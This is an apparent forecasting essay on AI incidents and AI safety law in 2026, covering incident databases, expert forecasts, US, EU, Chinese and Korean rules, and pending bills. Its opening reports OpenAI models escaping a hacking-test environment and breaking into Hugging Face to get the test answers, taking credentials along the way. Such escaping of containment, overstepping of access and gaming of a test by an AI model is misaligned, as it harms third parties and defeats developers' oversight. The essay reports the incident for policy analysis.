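The clearest serious incident involving frontier AI happened in July 2026 and killed nobody. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and, without being told to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

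The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had altered any public model or dataset. OpenAI later said the models had also used four accounts on four other services. A Hugging Face employee told readers of the company's later report that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

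The damage was far below $1 billion, but the incident matters for the forecast because developers lost control of a frontier model outside a laboratory. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

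Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved. The main response in Congress came on September 10, about eight weeks after the first disclosure, when Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1 and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

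That week Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The intrusion was only one reason for this activity. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development across the industry. The intrusion got attention and gave politicians an event to cite. Unlike the flash crash, which happened when a regulator already had the power to act, it did not lead to a rule within weeks.

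### What incident databases count

Incident databases record thousands of AI harms, most of them far smaller than these. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and volunteer editors, and includes any case in which an AI system is implicated in causing, or nearly causing, harm. The AIAAIC Repository also relies on editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards.

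In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases, screened the OECD's stories for actual harm and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two thirds came from the OECD monitor alone, so the choice of database changes the total severalfold. The companies that provided or used the AI systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and the record consists mainly of incidents that journalists noticed.

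The totals are rising quickly. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, and the OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Mengesha and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to interpret. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

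Suppose people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and databases recorded the same share of harms in both years. A 55% rise in recorded incidents would then mean that harm per use had fallen by about 22%. If databases had recorded a larger share in 2025, harm per use would have fallen further.

The share of AI harms that databases record can rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each mishap less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect. If so, actual harm may have grown faster than the recorded totals, but no one has measured this well.

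Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton (2026), an editor of the AI Incident Database, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* the 148 entries the database added from May to July 2026. They include a large group from Kosovo because Atherton had seen reports of fake election videos there and searched for earlier cases. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Another of the new entries concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Because editors add older incidents like this one, figures for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out.

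An entry can also represent almost any amount of harm. In the roundup, the Minab strike and a system that skipped graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony each count as one entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because three of the 2025 entries each described many people. Three other 2025 entries were safety tests with no victim.

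Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses methods from epidemiology to estimate the usual delay between an event and its report, and then to reconstruct when events happened. It also uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from surges of public attention. These methods work best for common harms and can do little to estimate the chance of an event that has happened once or never.

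### Six to eleven times as many by 2030

A statistical forecast from January 2026 projects that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Its main model is a Poisson regression, which here assumes that the expected number of incidents is multiplied by a constant factor each year. The model allows a break in the trend around 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb steeply, and gives recent years more weight. A second model, a logistic regression, divides each year's total among types of harm. Many simulations with slightly different assumptions then produce a range that should contain the true number nine times out of ten.

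The forecast of a sixfold to elevenfold rise implies roughly 2,200 to 4,000 incidents in 2030, up from 362 in 2025. If growth is steady, that is an increase of 43% to 62% a year. Incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, which is within that range.

The forecasters tested the method by hiding the data for 2022 to 2024 and predicting it from earlier years. It did not always beat a simple baseline that extended the recent average, though it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. These results give modest support to a five-year projection. The model also sets no limit on growth, although growth cannot continue indefinitely once most people and companies use AI. About half of the reports behind the model came from one person, so if that person stopped reporting, the recorded total could fall while AI became more dangerous.

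Even an accurate forecast of the total number of incidents would be little help in predicting a major one. Six times as many incidents would mean roughly six times the chance of a very large one if the mix stayed the same, but the mix is changing. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Thousands more voice-cloning scams would cause a great deal of harm without making a single event with 100 deaths much more likely.

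### What the LEAP panel expects

For rare, large events, the alternative to counting is to ask careful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that an "AI-driven" event would kill 50 or more people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

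The median expert put this at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though this is only an approximation because the product of two medians need not equal the median forecast.

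If *p* is the probability of an event within *t* years, the constant hazard rate that would produce it is

−ln(1 − *p*) / *t*.

For the experts, this comes to about 3% a year up to the end of 2031, and 4% a year when averaged to the end of 2035 or 2050. For superforecasters, it rises from about 3.5% to 5%. Both groups seem to expect a fairly steady risk that grows a little, rather than a short period of extreme danger followed by safety.

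Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The Minab strike, which happened less than three months before the survey opened, fits the military category. If most respondents thought such strikes counted, a 16% chance of another by 2031 looks low, given how widely armed forces now use AI for targeting. Either they read "AI-driven" strictly, or they believed the press reports that blamed humans.

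Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. In the institute's other results, the median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The additional $24 billion a year would come from many separate crimes, so it could continue for decades without meeting this threshold for a major incident. If progress is rapid, the median expert also gives a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

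Experts in the MIT study that defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage seem much more pessimistic. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, which is higher than LEAP's figure for a much smaller death toll by 2050. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the number. More importantly, the study's definition includes intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and it does not require the harm to come from a single event.

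### Why Metaculus forecasters said 80%

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast. In October 2025, its users gave an 80% chance that an "event precipitated by AI malfunction" would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage (in 2021 dollars) before 2032. They gave a 40% chance to a similar event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The table shows these forecasts and LEAP's as yearly rates.

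| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 35% | 2% |
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% | 4% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 70% | 5% |
| Metaculus users | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% | 8% |
| Metaculus users | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 80% | 26% |

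The lower financial threshold explains part of the gap. Software failures that cost $1 billion are not rare. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. AI had no known role in that failure, but an AI agent could make the same kind of mistake. A $100 billion loss would be nearly twenty times as large.

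Different thresholds cannot explain the whole gap between the forecasts, though. The 1,000-death question requires twenty times as many deaths as LEAP's question, or twice the financial loss. Almost any event that met the higher threshold would also meet LEAP's. A consistent forecaster who gives the 1,000-death question a 40% chance before 2032 therefore has to give LEAP's at least about 40%, but the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply 16%.

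The rules of attribution probably matter too, but they can raise or lower a forecast. An AI malfunction could "precipitate" a disaster that people and older software then made far worse, so on one reading this test is looser than "AI-driven". But "malfunction" seems to exclude criminals who use a working model to attack a power grid, and LEAP's respondents named cyberattacks among the most likely causes. A strict rule can reduce a forecast to almost nothing. Another Metaculus question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), required that the disaster be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Users gave it 1%, and it resolved as No. It also had a tighter deadline and covered a narrower type of harm, but investigators often take years to agree on who carried out a cyberattack, let alone on whether AI made it possible.

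The gap may instead reflect who made the forecasts. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who spend time on AI disasters may be more worried about them than most. The institute recruits its panel and asks everyone the same questions. Even so, the panel's own groups disagree by a factor of two, and the highest figure came from the superforecasters, whose track records are the best reason to trust any of these forecasts. The surveys were also about eight months apart, but that should have narrowed the gap, since models became much more capable in between.

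Experience so far slightly favours a rate below 26% a year. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without an undisputed AI malfunction that caused 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a constant rate of 26% a year, the chance of four such years would be about 35%, which is too high to rule that rate out. Far fewer people relied on AI agents in 2023 than in 2026, so the early years are weaker evidence about the later ones. The true rate for incidents of that scale is probably between LEAP's 4% and the 26% that Metaculus users implied. It is probably above 4% because $1 billion is a much easier threshold to reach than $100 billion.

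## Which AI safety rules already bind, and forecasts of stronger ones

Frontier AI developers already have binding safety duties in the European Union, California, South Korea and China. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but in June 2026 its government forced two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then held back a new model because officials asked it to. The mildest standards have therefore arrived. The strictest also exist, but so far only as a Chinese system built mostly to control speech and a European regulatory power that is four months old.

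| Rule | Applies from | Who has to comply | Level | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | August 15, 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public | 3, but mainly about content | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | All providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 2, plus a power to withdraw models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
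| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | 1 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | 2 | Damages to injured users |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | AI businesses, with extra duties above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
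| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | Much the same companies as SB 53 | 1 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Disclosure laws in the states

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said it filled "a void Congress has left open". The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million penalty, which is less than a day's revenue for any company earning more than $500 million a year.

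California and New York define an AI incident narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their laws with a draft federal bill from June 2026. The state definitions mostly require actual harm, such as a death or a loss of property, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A developer whose model escapes its control without hurting anyone may therefore have nothing to report. Such near misses, like the DC-10 door failure over Windsor, are probably the most useful thing a regulator could hear about. The state laws also limit catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident. The federal draft omitted that limit, so it could have covered harm that builds up over many separate events, as road deaths do.

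New York's amended RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It is already law but does not bind companies until January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators passed their own bill, SB 315, in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the provider must also test the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the model against attack, and report serious incidents. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

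These duties barely meet level 2. The Act sets the goals and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and it lets each developer define its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. The main difference from California is that the European Commission can reject a company's safety measures as inadequate.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 it can also "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The power to restrict a model's availability seems broad enough to cover a model that is not yet on sale. If so, the EU has had a standing power to block releases, and so a level 3 standard, since August. If the Commission can act only after release, the power is closer to a car recall than to licensing.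 Either way, a company doesn't need permission to launch, so the power is much weaker than the approval system for medicines.

On May 7, EU negotiators did agree to delay another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, because the technical standards were not ready. According to AI Central (2026), these duties now begin in December 2027 for standalone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had lobbied to exempt those products from the Act entirely. The deal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

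Incident reporting has started badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be partly responsible, since the duty to report depends on how one definition is read. Like California's law, the EU's is clearest about incidents that have already done serious harm.

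### South Korea and China

South Korean law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for managing safety incidents. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, and even the largest possible fine would be trivial for a frontier developer.

The Korean threshold matches California's but is ten times the EU's, so a model can have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Such disagreements over definitions and scope "may seem small", as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, but they have often obstructed legislation.

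China reached level 3 first, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and in practice it waits for clearance before launching. Models used only inside a company are exempt. Whether this is a safety standard is debatable, because the measures tell companies to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot might say rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon. The Chinese rules are better evidence of how fast a government can set up a licensing system when it badly wants one than of how fast governments respond to physical danger.

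### The chatbot law came after the deaths

SB 53 is about disasters larger than any that frontier AI has clearly caused. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that came after teenagers had died.

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and Sewell Setzer died in February 2024. Few people knew of the case until his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. Adam Raine died in April, while legislators were considering the bill. They passed it in September, about two weeks after his parents sued OpenAI, and Newsom signed it on October 13. That was about 20 months after Setzer's death and just under 12 months after Garcia's lawsuit. The second interval is close to the 11-month median for the historical trigger events.

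A Belgian man had killed himself earlier, in 2023, after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The case made headlines in several countries but led to no law. Counting from his death, California took about two and a half years to pass its law. As with steamboats and dinitrophenol, the lag looks shorter if one starts from the death that legislators acted on.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for children. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses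 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Because the state wrote these requirements, the law is level 2, one level above SB 53.

Deaths may not be the only reason for stricter chatbot rules, since a suicide protocol is much easier to specify than protection against an AI-assisted biological attack. The same day Newsom signed California's companion-chatbot law, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He argued that the bill might amount to a ban on chatbots for children. New York's milder companion-chatbot law, part of its 2025 budget, took effect in November 2025, two months before California's.

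### Washington acts without a statute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and White House staff drafted an executive order in response. In May President Trump cancelled a version with stricter requirements, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some officials wanted mandatory testing before release, but David Sacks, an adviser who had run White House AI policy, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period.

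Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

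Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the directive removed both models from public access. Americans probably lost access too because a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people can't easily check each one's nationality. House members of both parties wrote to ask what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, according to Rep. Liccardo's office.

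Next, on June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested the limited launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been planning open access. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The government's request had delayed the public release by at least twelve days.

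In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework called for in the June order, but it did not publish it. Five Democratic senators objected to the secrecy and argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating models requires legislation (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority, allow outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

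It had no dates until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies then agreed with the government's "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, so they do not count as standards at any level, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

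### Does the government now approve releases?

In practice the arrangement does bind, at least sometimes. The Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only, and says that OpenAI knew what had just happened to Anthropic and that every later developer will know it too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a Senate bill to license frontier models would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach.

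Those descriptions go further than the public evidence, which consists mainly of one directive against models already on sale and one request that a company accepted. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials clear every frontier model or only those whose hacking abilities worry them. They also can't tell what would happen to a company that refused.

The legal basis is even weaker. The June order creates no power to stop a release and states that it is not meant to. That leaves export-control law, which is binding and lets the Commerce Department act quickly, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission could after the flash crash. But it governs who may receive a technology, not whether the technology is safe, so a company could in principle comply by serving only Americans. The Center for American Progress says the administration is acting without "any explicit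 statutory authority from Congress".

This forecast therefore does not count the federal arrangement as a level 3 standard. It is a close call, because the forecast did count the old drug law, which turned out to cover recombinant insulin. But that law made the seller prove that the insulin was safe and effective. Export control requires no such proof, and the administration could drop its approach without a vote in Congress or even a public announcement.

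### Three bills and a secret draft

Democrats and a few Republicans have proposed putting such a process into law. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
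| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest level | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three reach level 3 because they would let the government block a model. FRONTIER would skip level 2, so officials could stop a model without first writing down what makes one safe. MONITOR is the most similar to drug approval. SAFE would give companies requirements to meet and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that still seemed unacceptably dangerous.

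SAFE also goes further than the other two on AI systems that build better AI systems. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. The sponsors' release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), says SAFE would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules. Jacobs complains in the release that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If SAFE passes, there will be a strong case for counting the Hugging Face intrusion as its trigger event, although that incident fell far below every threshold used here.

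SAFE's weakness is that most of its duties would not begin until 18 months after it was signed, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. If it were signed in mid-2027, the act would take full effect around the end of 2028. In this forecast, level 3 would start on the day the emergency power began, even though companies would not have to meet the government's safety standards for another year and a half.

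FRONTIER has changed the most. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23, only seven weeks after the draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan's revised version drops the override. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of that version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

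In September Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would require AI companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text. These terms come from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters, as summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

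The other proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If Congress passed the draft, the United States would gain a level 3 standard, but the government might block fewer models than it would with the improvised powers the law would replace.

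### A new Congress and the same president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then will expire. That is a small obstacle, because members can reintroduce them within days and the new majority will choose which ones get hearings and votes. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican opponent of binding AI rules who said in September that AI companies "can self-police", will also lose the speakership.

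President Trump is a larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He still opposed legislation when he announced the Joint Commitment two weeks later. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a strong bill needs either his signature or many Republican votes, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor.

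The president may still sign a bill. Between June 2 and June 12 his administration went from disclaiming mandatory licensing to forcing two models off the market, so its stated principles are a poor guide to what it does when a particular model alarms it. He also seems to object to Congress limiting AI companies, not to the government having power over them. A bill that mainly confirmed powers his officials already use might be easier for him to accept than SAFE. If he refuses every bill, the next chance comes with a new president in January 2029. If SAFE became law that spring, most of its duties would begin in the autumn of 2030.

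Of the six steps from accident to law, AI now has public attention and several finished proposals, but not the vote. Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the July version of FRONTIER, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The election has probably reopened it for a time, but the drug bill of 1933 took five years to pass despite a friendly president and large majorities.

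### When experts expect a government to stop a release

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

If those years mean the end of each year, the experts' hazard rate is about 11% a year until the end of 2028, 20% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 17% a year from 2031 through 2034. Even the 11% rate is about three times the rate the panel's forecast implies for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Both forecasts come from the same survey, so the gap can't be due to different groups of forecasters.

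Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld an earlier Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They saw the EU's Article 93 as the earliest plausible means of imposing a restriction. Those who expected a later one argued that governments don't need to act when companies hold back voluntarily. They added that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, not whether a company may publish it.

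Events since the survey closed on June 10 support parts of both arguments. The directive against Anthropic showed that the US government was willing to act against a particular model, though it did not count as a release restriction. The GPT-5.6 delay came much closer. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but officials had concerns about the powerful new model, and OpenAI agreed to their request to delay public access. Because this was a request and not an order, it was not a release restriction under this forecast's definition. No later action that has become public appears to meet the definition either.

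Under a looser definition, the event that the panel's median forecast placed in 2030 happened 16 days after the survey closed. If companies keep agreeing to requests, the government can delay one model after another without issuing an order, and the panel's question could stay open for years while officials exercise the control it was meant to detect. The United States would then probably issue an order only if a company refused a request. In Europe, the Commission has its own power and doesn't need Congress or the President to act, but a developer that expected the Commission to object could launch in the United States first and postpone its European release, which would not count as a restriction either.

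## Does the historical comparison carry over to AI?

None of the eleven technologies that went on sale in the United States without a safety standard got one in its first nine years. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, however, began to apply less than three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Congress has still passed no AI safety law after four years, which is consistent with the earlier cases. The historical rate was therefore much too slow for mild laws and for the world as a whole, but it could still be about right for a strict American law.

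An argument for adjusting the rate has to be based on a difference between AI and cars, medicines or boilers. Some popular arguments are not. For example, the historical lags already include much of the effect of lobbying, because lobbyists fought the drug bill of 1933 as they now fight AI rules.

### Dangers discussed in advance

Lawmakers can act on a predicted danger, as California did, and people have discussed AI's dangers unusually widely before any disaster. Sometimes news of what a model can do is enough to persuade lawmakers, even when nobody has died. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support a federal bill.

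The best reply is that experts also warned about software and steamboats, and Congress ignored them for decades. Concern about AI also rises and falls. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that this made a backlash inevitable. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Advance discussion probably does more to explain why Congress has finished bills to consider than when it will vote on them.

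### Companies that ask for rules

Early aviation companies asked for a strict law and got one in about twelve years, and AI companies are now asking for one too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure laws are no longer enough and proposes a system modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would check each large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

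In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

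Unlike the early airlines, AI companies have no shortage of customers, but each is afraid of falling behind the others. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. He says that a company would go out of business if it refused to release its next system until it knew how to control it. A law that binds every company would remove that penalty.

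Critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. But the aviation companies of 1926 were also self-interested, and they still got the law they wanted.

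A stronger objection is that companies' requests for regulation have not worked yet. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Companies can also ask for regulation in general but resist specific rules, as car makers did in 1966, and critics call Anthropic's own draft bill too weak. These requests are still the best argument for expecting an earlier law, although aviation is the only clear precedent.

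### A handful of developers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies that can build frontier models, and suggests that with so few, the government could test the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. Having so few companies makes a law easier to write and enforce, but not necessarily easier to pass. The three companies that dominated American car making for decades could agree on a lobbying position far more easily than hundreds of steamboat owners could.

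Nuclear power and recombinant DNA both met the same five conditions before they did any known harm. AI meets two of them, because it has few developers and experts have named specific dangers. It partly meets a third, because CAISI already has expert staff who test models. But the institute warns that a testing requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new releases.

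AI does not meet the two conditions that looked most important. American AI developers do not need anything that a government owns or pays for, and private companies already earn a great deal from the technology. On this evidence, AI looks more like software in 1988 than nuclear power in 1954. AI might have met the revenue condition in 2021, but almost nobody outside the field was asking for a licensing law then.

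### Cars or nuclear weapons?

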